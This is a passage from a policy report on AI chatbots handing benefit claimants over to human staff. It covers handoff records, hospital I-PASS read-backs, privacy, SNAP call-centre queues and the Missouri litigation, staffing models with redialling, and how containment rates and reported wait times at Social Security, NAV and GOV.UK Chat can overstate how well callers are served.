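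Commercial products now provide much of what NAV's advisers wanted. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes three: Microsoft's Copilot Studio passes on the conversation and selected data, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the full email thread. None of the examples includes a check that the person taking over has understood the material.

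A summary can also be wrong, and a record with more entries is more likely to contain an error. If each of the nine entries in Ana's record had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, about 37% of such records would contain at least one mistake. Denise would probably not notice every mistake, given how readily the caseworkers in Los Angeles followed a chatbot's plausible wrong suggestions.

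Some mistakes would also change how Denise saw Ana. "Client has unreported income" and "client asked whether to report $200" could both describe the same call, but the first sounds like an accusation and the second describes someone trying to follow the rules. Quoting the user's question word for word, as Roitman recommends, avoids this error. If each entry also links to the part of the conversation it came from, Denise can check one sentence without reading the whole log.

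### Checking that the human has understood

Hospitals have studied handoffs for much longer than public agencies have, because doctors pass patients to one another at every change of shift. The best-known method is I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. In the last step, the doctor taking over repeats the main points in their own words so that the doctor handing over can correct any mistakes.

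*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) tested the I-PASS handoff method in nine children's units in the United States and Canada. Researchers measured errors for six months before and six months after each hospital introduced the method, covering 10,740 admissions.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm from care | 4.7 | 3.3 |
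| Harm that better care could not have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, while unpreventable harm hardly changed. This makes it less likely that patients had simply become healthier or that staff had become worse at recording problems. The doctors who classified the incidents also didn't know which period each came from. Spoken handoffs took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after, so the extra structure barely lengthened them.

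The study had no separate comparison group, so other changes in the hospitals may have contributed to the improvement. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine sites. The programme also included a two-hour workshop, role-play, feedback from senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the checklist itself.

Later studies confirm that training changes how people hand over, but the evidence on outcomes is mixed. Starmer, Spector and O'Toole (2022), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, followed 32 hospitals and found that the share of spoken handoffs in which the receiver repeated the main points rose from 31% to 83%. According to Patient Safety Solutions, major harm linked to handoffs fell by 47.1%, though this figure relies on doctors' own reports. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues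 (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, analysed 705 written handoffs and found better records for 18 months but no significant change in readmissions. A well-completed record therefore does not prove that the patient, or the benefit claimant, ended up better off.

I-PASS carries over to public services only in part. Both doctors in a hospital handoff are trained and can question each other, and the one taking over already has the power to treat the patient. In a public service, the automated assistant may be unable to explain why it wrote "gift", and the call-centre worker may have no power over the case. No study in this report tested I-PASS with software as the sender, so the error reductions found in hospitals can't be used to predict what an agency would achieve.

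The read-back is the part most worth borrowing. It could work even better in Ana's case than in a hospital, because the person who knows the facts is on the line. If Denise says, "Your cousin gave you $200, and you don't have to pay it back," Ana can correct her immediately. This would take a few seconds and catch mistakes by the assistant, Denise or the speech-recognition software. Denise would still need to interview Ana properly, because a read-back would not catch a fact that nobody had thought to ask about.

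### Privacy and consent

A more complete record is more useful to the human, but it also exposes more of the user's life. Ana might mention her sister's illness or her cousin's immigration status while explaining the money. Denise needs neither fact to arrange the interview, and the cousin never agreed to share anything with a benefits agency. Roitman advises passing on only what the next program in a chain needs, preferably as a structured summary, and leaving out personal details unless the task requires them. The same advice makes sense when a person takes over.

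Holding back too much would leave Denise without facts she needs, as happened to NAV's advisers. A sensible compromise is to show her the short record first and let her open the full conversation if Ana agrees and the case requires it. The agency can log who opens it and why. If Ana refuses to share anything, she should still get a human, because her consent would mean little if she needed to give it to reach one. She would then have to explain the problem again.

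CHAP's log is useful for audits because nobody can rewrite it unnoticed, but that permanence also makes it a bad place for sensitive information that the agency may later have to delete. Shahid and colleagues recommend keeping such material in a separate, encrypted store and putting only a reference to it in the log. They acknowledge that the draft does not fully solve the confidentiality problem.

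The assistant's guesses need particular care because they can stay on file after the call ends. If the assistant wrote "possible unreported income" and Denise established that the money was a loan, the suspicion shouldn't remain in Ana's file for the next official to find. CHAP can record a correction along with the original entry, the person who changed it and the reason. An auditor could use this record to check how often the assistant guessed wrong, but an official working on Ana's next renewal needs only the corrected version.

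### Knowing who has the case

Even when a case reaches the right office, the user may think it has been lost if nobody tells them what is happening to it. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact*, studied the chatbot for Atlanta's 311 service, which takes reports of potholes, missed rubbish collections and other non-emergency problems. They interviewed 11 residents, four community leaders and one government official, and watched them try the chatbot's main functions. They also analysed 144 comments from the city's user survey, from January 2023 to April 2024.

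When people checked on a report, the chatbot told them only whether it was open or closed. They wanted to know which department had it, what stage the work had reached and when to expect a result. One resident compared the process to a "black hole". Another gave the chatbot a case number, but it couldn't find the case because it had no access to the information. The resident then rang 311, where a member of staff found the case and explained its status.

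The official described a more serious fault, in which Atlanta's case system automatically closed chatbot reports at a preset deadline, even if nobody had dealt with the problem. A resident who saw "closed" might reasonably conclude that a crew had come. Opening a ticket is a poor test of a completed handoff because the ticket could close without any person accepting it.

Some reports were also inaccurate from the start. The chatbot matched keywords, so one user had to describe a broken sidewalk as a street problem to get a case. In 10 of the 16 interviews and 8 survey comments, people failed to file a report because of the location question. Many entered "Atlanta" without realising that the question referred to the city proper and not the metropolitan area, which has 140 municipalities. Staff who received a wrongly labelled report could not easily have known that the software had forced the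 user's choice.

The chatbot handled only 2.58% of the city's 311 requests by 2024, and most of the people interviewed were unusually interested in local affairs. The study therefore can't show how often Atlanta's residents lost track of a case. The same design would do far more harm in a benefits office, because a family's food budget matters more than a pothole. If Ana's request for an interview closed automatically after a day, she could see the word "closed", assume her renewal was finished and learn otherwise only when her payment stopped.

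One survey respondent suggested that when a report is overdue, the system should acknowledge the delay and prompt a member of staff to contact the person who made it. Zhou and colleagues likewise call for human oversight and clear rules on which cases take priority. An agency could go further and prevent its software from closing any case until a named worker has recorded what happened. Unfinished cases would then stay visible to the managers who decide how many staff to assign to them.

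## Staffing the handoff: queues, repeat calls and missed deadlines

Ana met her deadline because Denise was free to take the call. Most handoffs go into a queue instead, and the length of the queue depends mainly on how many staff are working and how long each case takes. Ana would have lost her benefit if nobody had answered in time, even if the assistant had recognised her request at once and passed on a perfect record.

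Boston 25 News' *Thousands of calls for SNAP help go unanswered in Massachusetts* describes an automated helpline that failed to transfer callers to staff. David Smith, who receives disability payments, called the state's helpline after getting a letter that cut his monthly SNAP benefit from about $250 to $31. After he entered his Social Security number and year of birth, the automated system told him it could not connect him because of high call volume, and hung up. State figures show thousands of such calls in 2026. An advocate blames a shortage of caseworkers and federal changes that make each case take longer. The state now faces a lawsuit.

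### Holmes v. Knodell

A similar failure in Missouri has led to a court ruling. SNAP applicants there have 30 days to complete an interview, but the state has federal permission not to schedule one, so it sends them a letter telling them to ring its call centre. In *Holmes v. Knodell*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri ruled in May 2024 that the system was so overloaded that it violated applicants' constitutional right to due process.

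Mary Holmes, who has throat cancer and chronic lung disease, had no internet connection or reliable transport. In January 2022 she paid a relative to drive her to a local office, where she handed in her application and asked for an interview. Staff refused and told her to expect a call. She answered that call two days later, but the system never connected her to anyone. When she rang the centre, 472 people were ahead of her in the queue, and she waited two hours without reaching a worker. The next day there were 692. In February the department refused her application because she had not completed the interview. After she sued, it interviewed her and approved her.

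Once the queue reached a set size, the phone system estimated each new caller's wait and added a margin, which was two hours on the interview line in May 2023. If the total ran past closing time, the system played a recording and ended the call. The centre closed at 6 p.m., but in the first half of 2023 it routinely began turning callers away by 2 p.m. In July it turned away 64,053 calls to the interview line. Callers who got through that month had waited more than 50 minutes on average.

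The department had between 200 and 300 call-centre staff for all its phone, chat and text work. It estimated that answering 80% of interview calls within two minutes would take about 400 people doing nothing else. Early in 2023 it changed the recording to suggest live chat, the website or a local office. It also began to label these calls "redirected" instead of "deflected".

Other routes were little better. Software called most new applicants only once, and it never called back anyone who pressed 2 to say they had no time. Callers could book an appointment only after entering the queue, so those the system turned away could not book one. Another plaintiff, Ms Davis, tried twice to complete her interview through the department's web chat, which sent her back to the call centre.

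On the 30th day, the department's software denied every application without a completed interview, however often the applicant had tried to get one. These procedural denials made up more than half of all denials in July 2023. Judge Douglas Harpool ruled that eligible applicants have a property interest in SNAP benefits and that denying them regardless of their efforts to get an interview was arbitrary. Nobody had found Holmes or Davis ineligible. The phone system had de facto authority over their cases because they could not get through to staff.

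### After the ruling

In March 2025, after the ruling, callers to the interview line still waited nearly 50 minutes on average, and the system turned away 50,488 calls. The court also reported that 48.22% of applications failed solely because of a missed interview. That figure may instead be a share of denials, which is what the court's earlier order had asked the state for.

In 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri set targets for the state in *Holmes v. Bax*, the same case renamed for the department's new director. Ninety per cent of callers were to wait no more than 20 minutes, and no more than 20 per cent of applications were to fail for lack of an interview. The department also had to review its call-centre staffing every quarter.

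Missouri appealed, and Courthouse News Service's *Missouri resists SNAP reforms at Eighth Circuit* reports that the state's lawyer stressed how much the department had been changing its system. Judge David Stras suggested that a narrow order, with penalties for disobeying it, might be enough.

On 19 August 2026 the appeals court upheld the due-process finding but cancelled the remedy. Shepherd (2026) wrote for the court in *Holmes v. Bax* that a hearing after a refusal is inadequate for people who need the benefit to buy food, and that giving applicants real access to an interview the state requires was a comparatively modest burden. But the court held that applicants cannot sue under the sections of the SNAP statute at issue. It found the statewide order too broad because it covered every applicant in Missouri, not only those who had sued. It also found that the district court had failed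 to consider whether an ordinary legal remedy, usually money, would be adequate.

The case then went back to the district court. The appeals ruling confirms that Missouri violated two applicants' due-process rights, but it leaves no court order limiting how long anyone can be made to wait. In Alaska, a federal judge reached a similar conclusion about the SNAP statute in May 2026, according to KYUK's *Federal judge sides with state in Alaskans' lawsuit over SNAP delays* (2026). Alaska was processing only 29% of applications on time, and the average application took 47 days. The plaintiffs plan to appeal.

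Many people in Missouri still lose SNAP for procedural reasons. According to KBIA's *Missouri sees a decline in SNAP users, despite rising food prices* (2026), the department attributes about 66.3% of case closures to people who did not return a mid-year form or complete their annual renewal paperwork. Income above the limit accounted for 6.5%. Some people may have skipped the paperwork because they knew they no longer qualified, so the 66.3% does not measure wrongful closures. KCUR's *More Missourians need SNAP benefits* (2026) reports that the state has also required documents proving certain household expenses since 1 October. Requests for more documents can lead to more calls.

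### Why the usual staffing formula falls short

*Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) uses call-centre records from the Missouri case to estimate how many staff such a service needs. Call centres often make this estimate with a formula called Erlang-A, which assumes that calls arrive at random, that each caller has limited patience, and that a caller who gives up never calls back. Under these assumptions, each caller who hangs up shortens the queue, which partly relieves an overloaded line.

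SNAP applicants who hang up still need the interview, so most of them call again and add to a later queue. Federal guidance for SNAP call centres mentions the Erlang-A queueing model but says standard models may not fit.

Daw and colleagues therefore built a model in which people can return in four ways. Some callers give up waiting and redial within hours, while others call again several days later. Some people who reach a worker have to call again, such as to provide another document. Successful applicants return months later to renew. People leave the model only if they give up for good, which the model counts as a procedural denial, or stop receiving benefits without renewing.

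The researchers treat calls as a continuous flow, a reasonable approximation for a centre that handles thousands a day. When demand exceeds capacity, the number of people who give up for good each day settles at:

λ − cμ × γ / (γ + δ)

Here λ is the number of new applicants a day, c is the number of staff, and μ is the number of successful calls each worker completes a day. Recipients come back to renew at rate δ and leave without renewing at rate γ. The fraction is the share of successful calls available to new applicants, and renewals take up the rest. The formula does not include callers' patience or how often they redial. If staff can't serve everyone, some people eventually have to give up, and redialling only increases the number of calls they make before they do.

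One busy centre with 52 staff recorded about 2,930 calls a day. In the model's best fit, only about 620 of these came from new applicants, so nearly four in five were repeats or renewals. This is an estimate, because the records did not identify repeat callers and the researchers had to try a range of assumptions about how soon people gave up and whether they called back.

The table shows how many staff each method recommends to keep the average wait below one minute.

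| Call centre | Recorded staff | Erlang-A | Model with redialling | Erlang-A's shortfall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 32.5 | 13 | 52 | 75% |
| 2 | 52 | 125 | 194 | 36% |
| 3 | 72 | 203 | 217 | 6.5% |
| 4 | 51 | 58 | 58 | 0% |

Daw and colleagues emphasise a shortfall of up to 84%, but that figure comes from centre 1, which is a poor test, and uses a different target, keeping abandoned calls below 10%. Centre 1 received about 228 calls a day, each lasting about 21 minutes, which would keep only about nine people busy for a full day. The model's main formulas assume an overloaded centre, and this one does not appear to have been overloaded. Centres 2 and 3 clearly were, with shortfalls of 36% and 6.5%. Erlang-A probably does recommend too few staff for services like SNAP, but by much less than 84% where the queues were worst.

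The model can also compare hiring with other changes. Missouri had estimated that it needed at least 150 more staff to get waits below two minutes. Using the figures for centre 2, Daw and colleagues calculate that the state could achieve this with 50 more staff if calls took half as long. With no extra staff, calls would have to be 75% shorter, or recipients would have to renew once a year instead of every six months.

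The option without extra staff looks unrealistic, because a 75% cut would reduce a 22-minute call to about five and a half minutes. Yearly renewal may not help much either, because Shepherd describes Missouri's renewals as typically annual already. If so, the model overestimates how many calls come from renewals and how many yearly renewal would save. Hiring 50 people and halving the length of calls is more plausible, but 11 minutes is still short for an interview. Software could shorten calls by collecting facts beforehand, but federal rules reserve the interview itself for civil servants.

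### An illustrative queue with an assistant

A simplified example shows how much an assistant might help. All its numbers are illustrative. Suppose 600 new people an hour call an agency with 100 staff. Calls take 12 minutes, so staff can serve 500 people an hour. Of those who fail to get through, 80% ring again. Once the queue has settled, the total number of attempts an hour, A, satisfies:

A = 600 + 0.8(A − 500)

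This gives A = 1,000. Half of all attempts fail, and after those 500 failures, callers try again 400 times and give up 100 times. Most people get through eventually, so the share of failed calls greatly overstates the share of people who never get help, though it still reflects the effort callers have to make.

Suppose a manager wants no more than 10% of calls to fail. If people who gave up never rang again, 108 staff would be enough, because they would serve 540 of the 600 callers. With redialling, the same staff would face 840 attempts an hour, 36% of which would fail. Meeting the target would take about 118 staff.

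Next, the agency introduces an assistant that fully resolves 30% of new calls, leaving 420 people an hour for the original 100 staff. The staff can serve everyone only if calls average less than about 14.3 minutes. But the assistant has probably taken the easier cases, so the average call will now be longer.

| Per hour | No assistant, 12-minute calls | Assistant, 14-minute calls | Assistant, 18-minute calls |
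|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New callers who need staff | 600 | 420 | 420 |
| People served by staff | 500 | 420 | 333 |
| Total attempts | 1,000 | 420 | 767 |
| Attempts that fail | 50% | 0% | 57% |
| People who give up for good | 100 | 0 | 87 |

When calls last 18 minutes, the assistant resolves 180 people's problems an hour, but 87 others still give up. Callers who need staff are worse off with the assistant, since 21% of them never get through, compared with 17% without it. They are also likely to have the most difficult cases.

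The amount of staff time the assistant saves matters more than the number of calls it takes. Before it was introduced, callers needed 7,200 minutes of staff time an hour and staff could provide 6,000. To close the gap, the assistant would have to save 1,200 minutes an hour, or an average of 6.7 minutes for each of the 180 calls it resolved. If those calls would have taken only two minutes each, most of the shortage would remain.

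An 18-minute average implies that the assistant has created work as well as removing easy calls, for example because staff have to check its summaries or correct its wrong answers. Removing the easy calls could by itself raise the average to only about 17 minutes, even if those calls had taken no time at all.

The assistant also has to solve the problems of the 30% of callers it handles. If 60 of those 180 people later ring because its answer did not help, staff will have 480 callers to serve, and calls will have to average no more than 12.5 minutes. If an agency instead cut its staff by 30% to match the assistant's share of calls, the remaining 70 workers, taking 18-minute calls, could serve only 233 of the original 420 callers an hour, and the other 187 would give up.

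### Callbacks and appointments

Callbacks spare people from redialling and, if they are charged by the minute, from paying to wait on hold. In the example without an assistant, offering everyone a callback could reduce attempts from 1,000 an hour to 600. But staff could still serve only 500, so the callback list would grow by 100 an hour, or 800 over an eight-hour day. Callbacks can move work from a busy morning to a quiet afternoon, but they cannot make up for a permanent shortage of staff.

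Automated calls also have to connect the person with a worker. Missouri's software at first rang five applicants for every worker assigned to those calls, which was more than staff could handle. The department cut this to one, but people who answered could still be put on hold. The 2025 order would have required a text message before the call, encouraging the applicant to answer. A safer system would ring only when a worker was ready to speak and let people who were busy choose another time.

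Assistants can also start a handoff when the office is closed. If Ana asks for a person at 9 p.m., the assistant should record the time of her request and book an interview before her deadline. This works only if the agency keeps enough appointments free. Missouri had 15 phone appointments an hour for the whole state, or at most 180 in a 12-hour day, and people could use them for other business too. Its software usually had to make 1,300 to 2,500 calls a day to applicants who needed interviews. The scheduler also didn't take deadlines into account, so someone with a day left had no priority over someone with three weeks.

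### Stopping the deadline

An agency that can't offer an interview in time can still keep the delay from counting against the applicant. The 2025 order would have barred Missouri from refusing applicants for a missed interview if they had made reasonable attempts to complete one. Reasonable attempts included being turned away by the interview line more than once, waiting on hold for more than 15 minutes twice, or booking an appointment. The order would also have let callers turned away from the queue book an appointment.

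An agency could go further and stop the deadline clock at an applicant's first recorded attempt to call. This need not require much new technology. Missouri's interview line already asked callers for a case or Social Security number before placing them in the queue, so the department could have logged each attempt in their case. Applicants would gain little by calling just to buy time, because new applicants normally get no benefits until after the interview.

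Stopping the deadline protects an application but does not help the applicant buy food while they wait. It helps even less at renewal, because federal rules generally bar payments after a benefit period ends until the agency has renewed the case. Ana's application could be protected and she could still miss a month's benefits. Someone in her position also needs priority for an interview.

Evidence from SNAP renewals suggests that people are more likely to keep their benefits when they have more time to reschedule a missed interview. In *Program Recertification Costs*, Homonoff and Somerville compared recipients with interview dates earlier and later in the month. Those with later dates had less time to reschedule and were more than 20% less likely to renew. People who failed to renew because of a later date lost an average of $600 in benefits over the following year.

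People can lose more than the benefit. Homonoff, Lee and Meckel, in *The Financial Consequences of Being Denied Benefit Access*, linked SNAP records to credit reports and found that process-related denials increased debt and missed payments and lowered credit scores.

### Interviews on demand

Los Angeles County tested whether letting applicants choose when to call would reduce procedural denials. It had been denying about a third of applications because applicants missed interviews, roughly five times as many as it denied for ineligibility. Staff normally set the interview time without asking the applicant and sent the details by post.

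*Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials* (Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with the county that covered 64,711 online applications between October 2020 and May 2021. A randomly chosen three-quarters of applicants received a text or email with a number they could ring for an immediate interview. All applicants still got a scheduled interview. The table shows the share of applications the county approved.

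| Time after application | Standard process | With on-demand line |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 days | 14% | 27% |
| 30 days | 49% | 55% |

After adjustment for differences between the groups, the 30-day gain in approvals was 6.2 percentage points, or about 13%. The gap narrowed as applicants in the standard group got through later or applied again, but after five months people offered the line were still 2.8 points more likely to have received SNAP. The increase was concentrated among applicants who appeared eligible, so there was no sign that the line helped ineligible people get benefits.

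The line was well staffed. It received about 350 calls a day, and callers waited two and a half minutes on average. Calls lasted about half an hour, so they took up about 175 hours a day, or the full working day of about 22 caseworkers. During one surge, calls rose to three or four times their usual number and waits lengthened, but the researchers found no clear drop in the benefit to applicants. The surge was temporary, so this does not show that the line could cope with a permanent shortage of staff. The experiment also took place during the pandemic, when applicants' circumstances were unusual.

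Text-message reminders are a smaller change that can also help if people do not know that flexible interviews exist. Daw and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in Boulder County, Colorado, which compared reminders about flexible interviews sent by text and by post. People who received texts completed their interviews earlier and were 10% more likely to complete them. In Missouri, where applicants already knew they had to call, better reminders might only have lengthened the queue.

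Removing the interview altogether might not increase approvals. Giannella and colleagues cite earlier research that found no increase, perhaps because caseworkers use interviews to resolve missing or contradictory information that would otherwise lead to a refusal.

Missouri also offered interviews on demand, but its average wait in July 2023 was at least 20 times as long as in Los Angeles, and its phone system turned away tens of thousands of calls. Los Angeles applicants who never rang the special line still had a scheduled interview, and caseworkers tried up to three times to reach them. Most Missouri applicants got one automated call, then a letter telling them to ring the call centre.

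## Measuring whether people were helped

Missouri relabelled "deflected" calls as "redirected", which did nothing for the callers. Figures about automated assistants can mislead in a similar way. Software can easily count the people who never reached staff, but an agency must do much more work to learn whether they got what they needed.

### Containment and resolution

The containment rate is the share of contacts that end in the automated system without reaching a human, whether or not the person got any help. The resolution rate is the share of contacts after which the person had what they needed. The abandonment rate is the share of contacts in which the person gives up before getting an answer from the assistant or from staff. Waiting time runs from when someone asks for a human until one speaks to them, so it should include any wait for a callback.

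If Ana gives up on her failed call on the ninth day after asking for a person three times, the call counts as contained because it took no staff time. It is also unresolved and abandoned, and she never reached a person. The agency's average waiting time would probably leave her out, since agencies usually calculate it from the calls that staff answered.

The table follows 100 invented contacts with a benefits line.

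| What happened | Contacts | Contained | Resolved | Abandoned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The assistant met the person's need | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| The assistant answered, but the need remained | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| The person gave up on the assistant | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| The person asked for staff and gave up in the queue | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Staff met the person's need | 17 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
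| Staff answered, but the need remained | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **70** | **47** | **25** |

The assistant contained 70 contacts but met only 30 people's needs. If the agency also counted the ten people who gave up in the queue as contained, because they never reached a human, the containment rate would be 80%, and it would rise whenever a worse queue made more people give up.

Surveys and averages can also make the service look better than it is. If the agency surveyed only the 20 people who spoke to staff, 17 of them, or 85%, would say that staff had solved their problem. Suppose ten of the 20 waited on hold for 20 minutes and the other ten got a callback after an hour. Their average wait would be 40 minutes, but the agency would report ten minutes if it counted callbacks as no wait.

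Managers can still use containment to estimate how many contacts staff will not have to handle, and someone who only wants an office's opening hours doesn't need a human. But making it a target does harm, because the easiest way to raise it is to make staff harder to reach.

### Social Security's phone line

The Social Security Administration pays retirement and disability benefits in the United States. At Senator Elizabeth Warren's request, the agency's inspector general audited calls to its national phone number between October 2024 and September 2025. The audit report, *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2025), concludes that the agency's published figures were accurate and that its phone service improved.

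The agency had moved to a new phone platform in August 2024, with a chatbot that answers 74 common questions. Automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in the 2024 financial year and almost 2.9 million a month in 2025. The agency counted 68 million callers served in 2025, up 65%. These figures imply that automation accounted for the whole increase and the number of callers served by staff fell from roughly 37.5 million to 33 million.

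The agency counted a caller as served by automation if the system gave a response or completed a task and the caller did not go on to an employee. This could include someone who ordered a replacement Medicare card or someone who heard an answer that didn't help. Until April 2025, the agency counted responses instead of calls, so some earlier monthly totals may be too high.

The agency's main published measure was the "average speed of answer". The table compares it, in minutes, with two other averages that the auditors obtained.

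| | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reported average speed of answer | 13 | 30 | 7 |
| Wait for callers who stayed on hold | 51 | 100 | 19 |
| Wait for a callback | 109 | 152 | 62 |

All three averages fell by more than 40% between October and September, so the improvement was real. But the reported figure was always far below the wait callers experienced. When the expected wait was over five minutes, the system offered to call them back, and the agency recorded a wait of zero minutes for anyone who accepted the first offer.

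Over the year, 23.8 million callers got a callback and 9.3 million stayed on hold until someone answered. The reported average wait was 15 minutes. Adding the callback waits (about 109 minutes each for 72% of answered callers) raises it to about 93 minutes. A similar estimate for September raises the average from 7 minutes to 46.

None of these averages includes the roughly 25 million calls that ended without service. Some callers hung up, after an average of 22 to 38 minutes depending on the month. Others missed three callback attempts, or heard a message telling them to try later because every queue was full. In March 2025, 29% of callers who wanted an employee heard that message. The agency also cancelled any callback that staff had not made by the end of the day, so people who had followed the system's suggestion had to start again. Many people redial, so the 25 million calls came from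 a smaller number of people.

In the agency's post-call survey, 87% of respondents said it had solved their problem on the first contact. But the survey was open only to people who had spoken to an employee. Callers who dealt only with automation could leave feedback on the website, but that can't produce a reliable resolution rate because few people will go looking for a form. So the agency had no comparable figure for the 35 million calls that automation handled. It also had no median waiting time and no record of whether callbacks came when callers had been led to expect them.

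The agency made less of this public as the year went on. In March 2025 its website showed 15 phone measures, including the waits on hold and for callbacks. By August the agency had cut the list to the number of calls staff handled and the average speed of answer, with some charts comparing years. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* says the commissioner, Frank Bisignano, told lawmakers he had changed the measures to avoid discouraging people from calling. That concern is fair if a frightening number would put off someone who needs help, but a person deciding whether to call during a lunch break needs to know that the call will probably take longer than seven minutes.

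Warren told Nextgov that Bisignano had lied and that true waits were more than three times as long as he claimed. Bisignano said the agency was serving more people, much faster than before. The audit's evidence indicates that the service got faster, but that the number the agency chose to publish gave a poor idea of how long callers waited.

The dispute continued in June 2026, when Bisignano testified that the average wait had fallen below five minutes in May, according to The Daily Upside's *Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?* (2026). He added that waits in local offices had dropped from 30 minutes to 21, and that the backlog of initial disability claims had fallen by 32%. Kathleen Romig of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, replied that gains this large were hard to believe after such deep staff cuts. If the agency still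 counts callbacks as waits of zero minutes, the five-minute figure is a poor measure of the wait most callers face.

Other critics quoted in ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026) attribute the gains partly to temporary transfers of staff. The audit supports this explanation for the phone line. In July 2025 the agency began assigning about 1,000 local-office employees a day to the national number, and the reported wait fell from 13.3 to 7.5 minutes in a month. The auditors did not examine what happened to those employees' usual work. Shorter waits in local offices suggest that the transfers have not made service worse for visitors, but wait times don't measure whether a backlog of paperwork is growing.

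### When Norway hid its chatbot

An agency that wants to know whether its chatbot saves staff time can remove it and see whether more people call. Norway's welfare agency, NAV, came close to doing this. In September 2020 it put an icon for its chatbot, Frida, on every page of its website. It hid the icon in June 2022, though people could still find Frida through links on a few pages. NAV did this because demand had fallen and the chatbot needed accessibility fixes.

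McVey (2025), in *Chatboten Frida og utvikling i kanalbruk hos Nav*, analysed monthly contacts from October 2020 to December 2024. McVey, who works for NAV, used an interrupted time series, a method that looks for a sudden jump or a change of trend after an event. For each way of contacting NAV, the model was:

Y = b₀ + b₁T + b₂D + b₃P + e

Y is the number of contacts in a month, and T is the number of months since the start. D is 0 before NAV hid the icon and 1 afterwards, and P is the number of months since then. b₂ is the immediate jump, which the table gives, and b₃ is the change in trend. e is the variation the model doesn't explain.

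| Channel | Change in monthly use | Statistically significant |
|---|---:|---|
| Frida | −50,779 | Yes |
| Website search | +70,725 | Yes |
| Chat with staff | −6,470 | Yes |
| Phone calls | +7,837 | No |
| Written messages | +5,533 | No |

Use of Frida halved and use of the search engine more than doubled, so people had apparently been using the two for similar questions. Phone calls and written messages showed no clear change. McVey thinks this is because many people who contact staff want answers about their own cases, which Frida can't give.

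Chats with staff fell by a quarter for a different reason. People could start these chats only through Frida, so when NAV hid the chatbot, it also made some of its human advisers harder to find.

The study had no control group, and its estimates for calls are imprecise. The published p-value of 0.647 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 26,000 fewer calls a month to 42,000 more. NAV was receiving around 275,000 calls a month, so Frida's icon was probably preventing at most about 15% of them, and quite possibly far fewer. If the point estimates are right, there were about 13,000 extra calls and messages a month, or one for every four conversations Frida lost.

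NAV's surveys also suggest that Frida's help was limited. Between 2021 and 2023, 32% to 38% of respondents who used Frida said they got an answer, compared with 89% to 90% of those who phoned.

The company that supplied Frida, boost.ai, gives a much higher figure. Its case study, *How the Norwegian government used conversational AI*, reports that Frida answered more than 270,000 enquiries in the first weeks of the pandemic, and that 80% were "successfully resolved without escalating to a human service representative". The case study offers no other evidence that these people got what they needed, so the 80% is a containment rate, the share of enquiries not passed to staff. Frida may well have done better in those weeks than in the later surveys, because so many people were asking the same general questions about new emergency rules. But if the later answer rates applied, the company's figure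 would be more than twice the true one.

A contained conversation can also cost someone money. In a lecture at the University of Oslo, Verne (2022) showed a chat in which a mother asked Frida about parental benefit and pressed the button for students. Frida replied that the mother might not qualify, but did not mention a lump-sum grant she might have been entitled to as a student. If she had closed the chat there, NAV would have counted it as one more enquiry that needed no staff.

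### GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service built GOV.UK Chat and tested it in two public pilots. According to its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version, and 641 people then asked 2,670 in the GOV.UK phone app.

Specialists and automated tools rated 90% of the chatbot's answers accurate, up from 76% in the earliest test. Many of the other answers dealt with only part of the question. The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope, meaning those covered by published government guidance. If the 90% applies to the questions it answered, about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer. That is a good result for a tool that works from some 80,000 pages of guidance, but it excludes people who asked about something else, such as the progress of their own claim.

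In a follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. The survey seems to have had only 45 responses, which gives each figure a margin of error of about 13 or 14 percentage points even if the people who replied were typical. Some participants said the chatbot had saved them a call to a department, but the published results don't include how many people rang anyway, so they can't show how often the chatbot replaced a call.

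Users have to opt in to the chatbot, which became available in the app on 26 March 2026 without publicity. Hargrove (2026), in *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, reports that more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions by the official launch on 14 May. The app had 563,000 registered users that week, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, so fewer than one in 70 had tried the chatbot.

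The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's launch announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, cites unnamed research suggesting that the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions. Even if the guidance covers the subjects of half of all calls, callers may still want someone to confirm how a rule applies to them or to look at their file. NAV's experience gives reason to expect calls to fall by much less than half. The department could test its claim by inviting a random group of people to use the chatbot and comparing how often they call with how often everyone else does.

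GOV.UK Chat now asks users to clarify ambiguous questions. The Government Digital Service added this after finding that the web version sometimes didn't answer questions it could have handled. The chatbot doesn't try to answer questions outside its scope, and it can't pass users to a human. Some people in the pilots wanted an adviser who could see their personal information, and the Government Digital Service says it is working towards connecting users with departmental staff in the same chat.

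In August 2026, Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still described the tool as experimental. New users see a warning that AI can make mistakes, and every answer links to its source. Helplines remain open, but someone whose question the chatbot can't answer has to find the right number and explain everything again. The chatbot left 12% of in-scope questions unanswered, and the people who asked them would be a good group to follow up because it is already clear that the chatbot didn't help them.

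### The US tax agency's bots

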